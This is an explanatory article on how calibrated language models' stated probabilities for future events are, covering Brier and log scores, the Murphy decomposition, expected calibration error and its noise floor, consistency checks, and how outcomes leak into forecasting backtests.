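# How well calibrated are language models' probabilities for future events, and what does reinforcement learning do to them?

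## What does it mean for a model's stated probability to be calibrated?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It can give a probability when asked whether something will happen, and several start-ups now sell systems built to produce good ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, describes a typical case. After some Silicon Valley philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, the blogger asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely the US rate of these infections was to halve by 2040. The system, which uses a program to steer a general-purpose model through research, took five minutes and $8 of credits, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%. A human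 superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record on such questions, said 5–10%, depending on how one read the question's ambiguous wording.

Is 7% right? By 2040 the rate will have halved or it won't have, and neither result will settle the matter. The agreement between the three forecasters is mildly reassuring, though they could share a mistake. What anyone can check is how a forecaster's numbers hold up over many questions, and that is the idea behind calibration. The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, put it in terms of the long run: a forecaster is well calibrated if, of the events given a 30% chance, 30% turn out to occur, and likewise for other probabilities. In symbols,

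P(event | forecast = p) = p

for every value p that the forecaster uses. To apply the formula, collect all the questions on which the forecaster wrote p and find the share on which the event happened. That share should be p.

Overconfident forecasts are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies. For example, events given a 90% probability might happen 75% of the time, and events given 10% might happen 25% of the time. Underconfidence is the reverse, as when events given 70% happen 90% of the time. If a forecaster's probabilities are all ten points too high, neither term describes the error well.

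The formula describes a group of forecasts, so a single forecast can almost never fail it. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives each question x a true event probability p\* = P(y = 1 | x), which nobody observes. We see only the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If infections do halve, FutureSearch's 7% will look bad, but about seven of every hundred events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 7% do happen. A single contrary outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, includes a prompt that forbids both numbers unless an outcome is truly impossible or certain, with the explanation that confident errors are penalized most heavily.

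*The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequency has no relevance to the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a property of a forecaster's whole body of opinion. In practice this seems only partly right, because a good record does give some reason to trust the next forecast, to the extent that the next question resembles those in the record. A model could be overconfident about elections and underconfident about football, and the two errors could cancel in the pooled results. Astral Codex Ten points out that people have tested the new forecasting systems heavily on elections and wars a year or less away, but much less on slow, society-wide or plain weird developments. A question about colds in 2040 may not belong to the well-tested group.

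### Calibration without skill

Suppose it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is right each time. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days given 50%, but only the first helps you decide whether to take an umbrella.

The 50% in this example is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens. Anyone who knows the base rate for a set of questions can be calibrated on that set without reading the questions, by giving the base rate as every answer. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a forecaster who does this, using 3,000 yes/no questions from settled markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. A model that can't beat this forecaster has extracted nothing useful from the wording of the questions, even if it is well calibrated.

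Raw hit rates don't measure skill either. Astral Codex Ten points out that they depend on how hard the questions are, and that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow doesn't show skill.

A forecaster can also be skilled without being calibrated. One who gives 60% to every event that later happens and 40% to every event that doesn't is badly underconfident, but the forecasts separate the two groups perfectly. Anyone who notices the pattern can read later forecasts of 60% as "yes" and 40% as "no". Relabelling can't help a forecaster who always gives the base rate, because those forecasts don't distinguish one event from another. Miscalibration is therefore often easier to correct than a lack of skill. Scoring formulas such as the Brier score, which the next section explains, account for both calibration and skill.

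### Three numbers that pass for the model's probability

Researchers who write about "the model's probability" may mean any of three things. The stated probability is the number the model writes in its answer, such as FutureSearch's 7%. The token probability comes from the model's output layer, which assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) the model could write next, so a researcher can ask a yes/no question and read off the probability of "yes". The third is a frequency, the share of "yes" answers when a researcher asks the model the same question, say, 200 times.

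Treating these as three readings of one inner belief is a mistake, as *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) shows with the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

- If the model simply continues a text about the coin, its token probability for "heads" reflects how often people write "heads" in such texts. People's habits of writing need not match the behaviour of coins.
- If the model tries to call the next toss correctly, it should answer "heads" every time, because heads is always the better bet. The ideal token probability is then 1.
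- If someone asks the model for the chance of heads, the right response is to write 70%.

All three behaviours are correct for their task. In the second case, the token probability of 1 describes a policy for answering, so it isn't overconfidence about the coin. Similarly, a model that puts 0.99 on the token "no" when asked whether it will rain tomorrow or whether colds will halve by 2040 may only be picking the likelier answer.

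If the answer is a single word and the software samples at the model's own probabilities, the frequency of "yes" over repeated samples approaches the token probability of "yes" as the number of samples grows. Researchers use this to estimate token probabilities that a company keeps hidden. The frequency and the token probability can differ when the model reasons at length before it answers, because each run produces a different line of reasoning. The last token may be close to certain given the reasoning in its run, while the frequency averages over all the lines of reasoning the model might have taken. Token probability is also split between answers that mean the same thing, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", so someone has to decide which strings count as the answer.

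In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It picked A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it picked B every time, so it was evidently responding to the instruction. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. On some of their tasks, the most likely token's log-probability exceeded the next one's by more than 14 (natural log), which is odds of over a million to one. A 70/30 split requires a gap of only about 0.85. Since the prompt contained the probabilities, GPT-4o had nothing to forecast, so the experiment shows only that a model can state a probability of 70% for an answer it gives every time.

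Wagner and Abend favour using the stated probability to study calibration, arguing that it is the only number that refers directly to the event, short of training a separate probability estimator. But a model's stated probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss need not add up to 1, as token probabilities do by construction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that stated confidence shifts with the phrasing of the prompt, and that it mixes up whether the model is internally uncertain with whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. Still, they note that people and automated systems downstream see only the text, and so act on the stated number.

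No signal has consistently performed best in comparisons. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies in which stated confidence, token probability and agreement among samples each outperform another signal, and shows that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows which signal was tested.

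### The chance of an event and confidence in an answer

A model asked for the capital of Australia might write "Canberra, 95% sure". The 95% is the probability that the model's answer is right, and a reader can check that answer in an atlas straight away. FutureSearch's 7% is itself the answer. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) similarly distinguishes confidence in an answer that can be verified as correct or incorrect from a forecast that is itself the output and has one chance outcome as its only label.

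On a yes/no question, it is easy to convert between the probability of an event and confidence in an answer. A 7% chance of "yes" is 93% confidence in "no". But the conversion can hide errors. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to each of 100 events, of which 60 happen, and 30% to each of another 100, of which 20 happen. Its probabilities are ten percentage points too high in both groups. When they are converted into answers, the model says "yes" with 70% confidence to the first group and is right 60 times, and "no" with 70% confidence to the second and is right 80 times. It is right on 140 of 200 answers, or 70%, so its confidence looks perfectly calibrated even though it overestimated the chance of "yes" in both groups.

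"Confidence" can also mean, more loosely, how sure a forecaster is of the forecast as a whole. For example, one can be entirely sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, kept the two senses apart when they had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and a separate overall confidence between 0 and 1. They checked the match probabilities against observed frequencies, but did not treat the confidence figure as a probability that the predicted result was correct.

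### Chance and ignorance

Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is the chance that remains given everything knowable in advance, such as the one-in-six chance that a fair die will land on six. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty comes from missing information. A person who has forgotten whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra may give each a 50% chance, but an atlas would settle the question. Authors do not use the technical terms uniformly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense trace aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguity in the input, such as a question with several valid answers. In forecasting, most aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world, and careful wording doesn't remove it.

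Nearly every forecasting question involves both uncertainty that more information could remove and uncertainty that it could not. A web search before a football match can reveal that a striker is injured, but not that a shot will be deflected in the last minute. Schröder and colleagues chose football partly because low scores, draws and upsets leave a good deal of uncertainty even when one team is clearly stronger. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty shifts with time, since a line-up that nobody could have known a week ahead is public shortly before kick-off. For the question about colds, a model can look up the state of vaccine research, but not the results of trials that nobody has started yet.

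A single percentage doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the event and how much from the forecaster's ignorance. Two forecasters may both give a team a 50% chance of winning, one after careful study of two equal teams and the other without having heard of either, and both forecasts count the same when measuring calibration. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* models the event probability as a distribution and reports its mean as the forecast, so the spread can express doubt about the probability itself. For a single yes/no event, though, the overall probability of "yes" depends only on the mean.

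As a model learns more, its confidence on quiz questions with fixed answers can move towards 100% and stay calibrated. With real events, there is a limit to how confident it should become. For example, the best possible forecast of heads on a fair coin flip is always 50%, and moving it towards certainty would make it worse.

### Where the numbers come from

A model's probabilities result from several rounds of training with different targets. Pretraining makes each actual next token in a huge body of text more probable. Supervised fine-tuning does the same on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, so that the model answers requests instead of continuing them.

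After that, developers usually turn to reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, some procedure gives each a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. What varies is the source of the reward:

- In preference tuning it comes from people's ratings of responses, or more often from a second model that imitates those ratings.
- With a correctness-only reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever confidence the model states. This suits mathematics and coding, where, as Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observe, answers are definitely right or wrong.
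- In outcome-based training the model writes a probability for an uncertain event, and the reward is a score of that probability against what happened.

In each of these, the reward goes to individual responses. A model rewarded for calling the 70/30 coin correctly does best by saying "heads" every time. Rewards can train a model to write "70%" only if the response is itself a probability and the scoring formula gives 70% the highest average score.

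## How is calibration measured, and how large an error is noise?

Suppose a model has forecast 100 yes/no questions whose outcomes are now known. It gave 50 events a 90% probability, and 35 of them happened. It gave the other 50 a 30% probability, and 15 of them happened. The 30% forecasts match the observed frequency, while the 90% forecasts are 20 percentage points too high. The error is 0.23, 0.10 or 0.02, depending on the formula. Comparing models requires knowing what each formula measures and how much of the result could be luck.

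### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. In the example, each 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't, and the scores for that group add up to 12.5. Each 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't, and those add up to 10.5. The total is 23 over 100 questions, so the Brier score is 0.23.

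The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln p if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it didn't

A higher log score is better, and 0 is perfect. The example model averages −0.688, while always giving 50% would score −0.693. The model is 8% better than always giving 50% by the Brier score, but less than 1% better by the log score. The difference comes from the 15 events that the model gave 90% and that didn't happen. Each scores −2.3, and together they account for half of the model's total log loss.

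Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Both scores are strictly proper. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p. The event happens with probability q and costs (1 − p)², and otherwise the cost is p². The expected score is

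q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. So the best report is the true probability, q, and reporting p instead adds exactly (p − q)² to the average penalty. For events with a true probability of 70%, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21 per forecast, and reporting 90% adds 0.04.

If an event has probability q and a forecaster reports p, the expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. Reporting p instead of q lowers the expected score by q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

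Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. One could simply reward forecasters with the probability they gave to what happened, so that 70% on a correct "yes" earns 0.7. A forecaster who believes 70% then expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from an honest report, and 0.70 from reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery warn against this linear score, which they describe as intuitively appealing but improper. Accuracy, which counts how often the likelier answer was right, is proper but not strictly proper. Anyone who believes 70% gets the same expected accuracy from reporting 51% or 99%, so accuracy contains no information about calibration. (Whether a proper score also works as a training reward is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

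The two strictly proper scores, Brier and log, differ most for forecasts near 0 and 1. The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, while the log penalty has no limit and is infinite when an event given 0% happens. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.1% when the true probability is 5%, and another reports 50% when it is 54.9%. Both are off by 4.9 points, so each error adds 0.0024 to the expected Brier penalty. The first error adds 0.148 to the expected log penalty and the second adds 0.005, about thirty times less.

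Whether the Brier score or the log score is more suitable depends on what people do with the forecasts. One person might buy insurance when the chance of a flood exceeds 1%, and another might cancel a picnic when the chance of rain exceeds 50%. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a result that every proper score for yes/no questions can be written as a weighted average over such decision thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The log score is therefore better when rare disasters matter, though a few forecasts can then dominate the average.

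Evaluators often cap the loss to avoid infinities. *AlphaBet* treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when computing the log score, and proves that this makes the score improper. If an event's true probability is below 0.001, a forecaster expects a better score from reporting 0 than from reporting the true probability, though the gain is tiny.

Published Brier scores also come in two versions. For questions with several possible answers, *AlphaBet* adds up the squared errors over all the answers, which gives a range from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question this sum is twice the ordinary score, so 0.46 in one paper can mean the same as 0.23 in another. The score for spreading the probability evenly over K answers also rises with K. It is 1 − 1/K in this version, or 0.5 for two answers and 0.9 for ten.

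### Splitting the score into calibration and skill

A reliability diagram plots the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.3, 0.3), and one well below it, at (0.9, 0.7). If a model is overconfident at both ends, its points form a line flatter than the diagonal.

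The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, each of which has a meaning in this diagram. Let the forecaster use the values p₁, p₂ and so on, with value pₖ on nₖ of N questions, and let fₖ be the share of those events that happened. Let b be the base rate over all the questions. Then

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − pₖ)²
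- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution is their average squared distance from a horizontal line at the base rate, and higher is better. In the example, half of the events happened, so b is 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.25. Reliability is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, since only the 90% forecasts are off. Both observed frequencies, 0.7 and 0.3, are 0.2 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.04. The sum, 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.25, equals the Brier score of 0.23.

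Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same parts in a way that makes them easier to interpret. It replaces each forecast with the frequency observed for it, so every 90% becomes 70%. Reliability is the resulting improvement in the score, from 0.23 to 0.21, or 0.02. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than always forecasting the base rate, which scores 0.25, so resolution is 0.04.

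The split matters because models with the same Brier score can need quite different treatment. A second model might give 64% to half of these questions and 36% to the other half, and the events might happen at exactly those rates. It also scores about 0.23, but it has no calibration error to fix. The first model is better at separating events that happen from events that don't, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

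The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. If 5% of the events in a set happen, always answering 5% earns a Brier score of 0.0475, which is much better than the 0.23 in the example but takes no skill. Scores from different question sets therefore aren't directly comparable. Skill scores partly correct for this by dividing a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would make. With a reference score of 0.25, a forecaster who scores 0.23 has a skill score of (0.25 − 0.23)/0.25 = 0.08.

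The choice of reference can substantially change how good forecasts appear. Siegert evaluated forecasts of European summer temperatures using a relative of the Brier score for numerical quantities. The forecasts' resolution was 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run average, but 0.043 degrees relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature. Most of the difference came from a warming trend that anyone could have used. A base rate may be a similarly easy reference for a language model to beat when a market price or the status quo is available.

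Murphy's formula assumes that forecasts take a limited number of values. If every forecast is different, each observed frequency is 0 or 1, so correcting the forecasts to match these frequencies makes them all perfect, and the entire Brier score counts as poor reliability. Researchers therefore group similar forecasts into bins. But as Siegert explains, if they use the average forecast in each bin, the parts add up to a slightly different score from the Brier score of the original forecasts.

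### Expected calibration error and its floor

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common single number for miscalibration in machine learning. The researcher sorts forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the absolute gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − pₖ|

where pₖ is now the mean forecast in bin k. The example has a gap of 0.20 on half of the forecasts and none on the other half, so its ECE is 0.10. Unlike reliability, ECE is in the units of probability, and one can read it as "off by ten points on average". It doesn't reveal the direction of the errors, or whether they are spread evenly. A model that is ten points off everywhere also has an ECE of 0.10, although its reliability is 0.01, half that of the example model.

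A perfect forecaster would almost never get an ECE of zero. If a fair coin comes up heads 11 times in 20 tosses, a forecaster who gave 50% each time has a gap of 0.05 through no fault of its own. Since ECE takes absolute values, gaps above and below can't cancel between bins, and luck only ever pushes the total up. With n forecasts near 50% in a bin, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), and the expected gap is about 0.8 times that:

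expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(0.25/n)

The 0.8 is √(2/π), the ratio of the average absolute deviation to the standard deviation for a bell curve. The formula gives a floor of 0.09 for 20 forecasts per bin and about 0.036 for 126. Halving the floor takes four times as many questions.

The noise floor is lower for forecasts near 0% and 100%, where observed frequencies vary less. It is about 0.07 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 200 forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100% over ten bins. So an ECE of 0.07 on 200 questions is no evidence of miscalibration, and a difference between 0.06 and 0.08 doesn't show which of two models is better calibrated.

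If the 90% and 30% forecasts in the example had been exactly right, the expected ECE would have been about 0.04, compared with the observed 0.10. The 20-point gap at 90% is almost five standard deviations, far too large to be luck if the questions were independent. The perfect match at 30% is a little lucky, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a gap of about 5 points there.

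For squared errors, one can estimate the noise and subtract it. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) does this and derives a confidence interval. In the example, the correction lowers the reliability term from 0.020 to about 0.016. A bin's corrected error can be negative, as it is for the 30% bin. This is expected, since the estimate should average zero when the true error is zero.

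### What the choice of bins can hide

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a model gives 50 events a 60% chance and 35 of them happen, and gives another 50 a 90% chance and 40 happen. Each group is ten points off, so with separate bins the ECE is 0.10. If both groups share one bin, the mean forecast and the observed frequency are both 75%, and the ECE is zero. Narrow bins avoid this, but each contains fewer forecasts, which raises the ECE that even a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to get by chance.

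ECE therefore tends to be too high with few questions, because of noise, and too low with unlimited questions, because binning can hide errors but not add them. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated forecasters with known errors and found that each sample size has a number of bins that minimises the bias, and that this number grows with the sample. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a growth rate of the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the number of bins requires eight times as many questions. Ten bins may be sensible for a few thousand questions but too many for 200. Two ECEs are comparable only if the researchers used the same bins on samples of similar size.

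Pooling topics can hide errors in the same way, as when opposite errors about elections and football cancel. Reporting each topic separately reveals these errors, but it also increases the measured error expected from chance. A thousand questions split into five topics and ten bins leave an average of 20 per cell, so the typical gap from luck alone is again 0.09. For most current test sets, the best option seems to be a few broad topics chosen before looking at the results.

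### Newer measures

ECE can also give a better score to a forecaster who hides information, and more data doesn't fix this. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each true probability exactly gets an unbinned ECE of at least 1/3, however many questions there are, because no two of the probabilities are the same and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. A forecaster who answers 50% every time would have an ECE of about 0.004 on 10,000 questions.

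Binning reduces the incentive to misreport probabilities but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average doesn't increase its error under ECE, binned ECE or the other standard calibration measures, whatever the outcomes. A model that keeps its forecasts close to the base rate therefore has an advantage on these measures.

Their alternative, averaged two-bin calibration error, works as follows:

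1. Choose a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and put the forecasts below it in one bin and the rest in the other.
2. In each bin, add up forecast minus outcome over all the questions, and square the sum.
3. Add the two squares and divide by N².
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

In the example, the 90% forecasts exceed the outcomes by a total of 10 and the 30% forecasts by 0, so the squares add up to 100 at every cut-off. Dividing by 100² gives 0.01. Noise still adds to this measure, but the expected amount is the same whatever the forecaster reports (0.0021 here, if the true probabilities are 70% and 30%). Honest forecasts therefore have the lowest expected error. However, few readers will have a sense of how large an error 0.01 is on this scale.

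*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a calibration measure that is truthful for yes/no predictions may not be truthful when applied directly to the confidence a model states in its chosen answer. The paper provides a corrected version.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also measures the average absolute gap, but estimates it differently. The method fits a correction on one part of the data and tests it on another. For each held-out forecast, it uses only the direction of the correction, up or down, and records how far the outcome lay from the forecast in that direction, counting the distance as negative if the outcome lay the other way. Suppose the correction lowers 90% forecasts, and the events they predict happen 70% of the time in the held-out data. Each such forecast then contributes 0.20 on average. If the 30% forecasts are calibrated,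 the correction may still move them up or down by chance, but their contributions on new data average zero. The overall estimate is again 0.10, but noise no longer biases it upward.

The result is on average a lower bound on the true error, because a badly fitted correction understates miscalibration. Unlike ECE, it can be split into overconfidence and underconfidence. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting, so one has to choose between overestimating and underestimating the error. In tests where the true error was known, their estimator was among the most accurate of 17 for yes/no forecasts. A lower bound is well suited to showing that a model is miscalibrated. It is less reassuring as evidence that a model is well calibrated, so it helps to report the ordinary ECE and its floor as well.

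Good calibration on any of these measures doesn't show that a forecaster understands the events. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) proves that a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can drive a smoothed, squared relative of ECE towards zero on any sequence of events, even if an opponent sees each forecast before picking the outcome. The forecaster only has to track its past errors and choose forecasts that offset them. So reports of good calibration should always include a score that also measures resolution.

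### A hundred questions may not be a hundred tests

All the noise calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the 15 failures at 90% in the example were all questions about one election, such as who would win, which states would flip and who would become finance secretary. The other 35 forecasts at 90% all came true, so the gap that looked like five standard deviations would be the result of misjudging a single event.

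If questions come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of r, then N questions are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For 100 questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, that is 33. The ECE floor rises by a factor of about 1.7.

Repeated forecasts of the same event are an extreme case of dependent data, because they all share one outcome. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, studied the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes during basketball and American football games. Their basketball data contain 3.9 million probabilities but only 8,276 games, and games that share a team are not fully independent either. To account for this in their error margins, they drew teams at random with replacement within each season, weighted the games accordingly, and repeated the analysis thousands of times.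 *AlphaBet*, which has 797 forecasts about 230 events, similarly computes its error margins by resampling whole events, keeping all the forecasts for an event together.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's basketball results also show that a reliability diagram can miss an excess of collapses, games in which a team loses after reaching a high win probability. Earlier work had found ESPN's basketball probabilities broadly calibrated update by update. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner looked at the highest win probability that each losing team had reached. Collapses so severe that a calibrated feed should produce them in at most 5% of games occurred in 6.3%. Tests on individual forecasts could miss the same sort of excess in models that revise a forecast as news arrives.

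The same mathematics shows why a forecaster's worst moment is weak evidence of poor calibration. In November 2019, ESPN gave the Chicago Bulls a 96.9% chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers, and they lost. Even with perfectly calibrated, continuously updated probabilities, the eventual loser reaches 90% at some point in about 11% of games (as long as neither team starts above 90%). Anyone who searches a long series of forecasts after the outcome is known will usually find one that looks bad.

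### Checks that need no outcomes

Nobody can compute any of these scores yet for questions about 2040, but we can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. If it gives 50% to a Democratic victory and 60% to "anyone but the Democrat", the two add up to 110%, so at least one must be off by five points or more.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten such checks and applied them to eight models, asking each related question separately. To measure the size of a violation, they imagine the model as a bookmaker who offers its probabilities as prices, and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it whatever happens. For a model that gives a to an event and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

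−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero if a + b = 1 and about 0.01 for probabilities of 50% and 60%, which was the threshold for failure. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a sum of 100% by ten points, but the profit is nearly six times as large, because the same gap in probability is a larger difference in odds near 0 or 1.

The table gives results for four of the checks, on questions from forecasting sites and on questions that a model wrote from news articles. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, so they may not hold for current models. The correlations are across all the forecasters tested, and a positive value means less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores.

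| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failures (sites / news) | Correlation with Brier score (sites / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same answer | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

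The conditional check is the most promising, because it tracked forecasting performance on both sets, and more closely than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did (0.55 and 0.38). The best-known check, negation, correlated with performance in the wrong direction on the news questions. There were few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues say that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks.

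A forecaster can be consistent and still be inaccurate. One that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, though it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. A model could also have beliefs about the world that are consistent with each other but mistaken. Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it several related questions and adjusting the answers until they were consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

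Failing a check doesn't prove miscalibration either. A model that finds one set of articles when asked about A and another when asked about not-A may give probabilities that don't sum to 1, yet each series of forecasts could match the observed frequencies. A failure does prove that the model could have improved at least one of the two probabilities by combining the evidence. The checks are still useful for long-range questions because they can reveal contradictory forecasts before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that settle by 2028.

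### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about a model's calibration if the claim comes with the following figures:

- The number of questions and the number of separate events behind them, with error margins from resampling whole events.
- The Brier score, which version it is, and the score of a base-rate forecaster (and of a market or human crowd, if there is one) on exactly the same questions. If confident mistakes matter, the log score as well, with any cap on the loss.
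- Reliability, resolution and uncertainty, so that readers can tell poor calibration from lack of knowledge.
- A reliability diagram with the number of forecasts in each bin.
- ECE, the rule for choosing the bins, and the ECE that a perfect forecaster would get. The last is easy to simulate: treat the model's own forecasts as the true probabilities, draw random outcomes from them a few thousand times, and compute the ECE each time.
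- The direction of the error, overall and for a few broad topics.
- The number of unusable answers and how the researchers scored them. *AlphaBet* gives them the worst possible Brier score, 2, and dropping them instead can flatter a model that often fails to answer.

If a paper reports only one of these, the Brier score alongside a reference score on the same questions is probably the most useful. An ECE is almost impossible to interpret without the sample size and the bins.

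## How well calibrated are current models on events that have not happened yet?

All the scores in the last section assume that the forecaster didn't know the outcomes, which is hard to guarantee for a language model. The safest test is to ask questions whose outcomes are still unknown and score the forecasts once they are known. This can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Researchers therefore often run backtests, in which they limit a model to information from before some past date, ask it about events after that date, and score the answers immediately. A backtest is fair only if no information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Such information often does reach it, which researchers call leakage.

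### How outcomes leak into a test

Search engines can reveal later events even when results are restricted by date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, and restricted the results to January–September 2024. One page was dated 14 January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Websites often edit articles without changing the date, and the sidebar of an old page may show current news. Even unchanged pages can hint at later events, because a present-day search engine selects which ones to show. A search for "wuhan", restricted to dates before December 2018, prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

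A model may also have learned the outcomes from its training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls this parametric leakage and warns that it can remain even when a test restricts the model's inputs by date. Companies publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, but Paleka and colleagues advise against relying on it. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally said it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. That may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. Using only events from after the model's release is safer.

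The choice of questions can leak outcomes too. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can only have settled by 2025 if the answer is no. A model that knows the test date can infer this without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set had settled early, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason.

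Early settlement also distorts measured calibration, even if the model doesn't notice the trick. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2036, and five of them happen in the first year. A backtest at the end of that year contains only those five, because the other 95 questions are still open. Events given a 30% chance therefore appear to happen every time, even though the forecasts may be well calibrated. To avoid this, researchers should keep only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible outcome by the test date.

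Questions that researchers write from news articles after the events have a related bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such set, Paleka and colleagues answered over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly with weak classifiers that relied on shortcuts.

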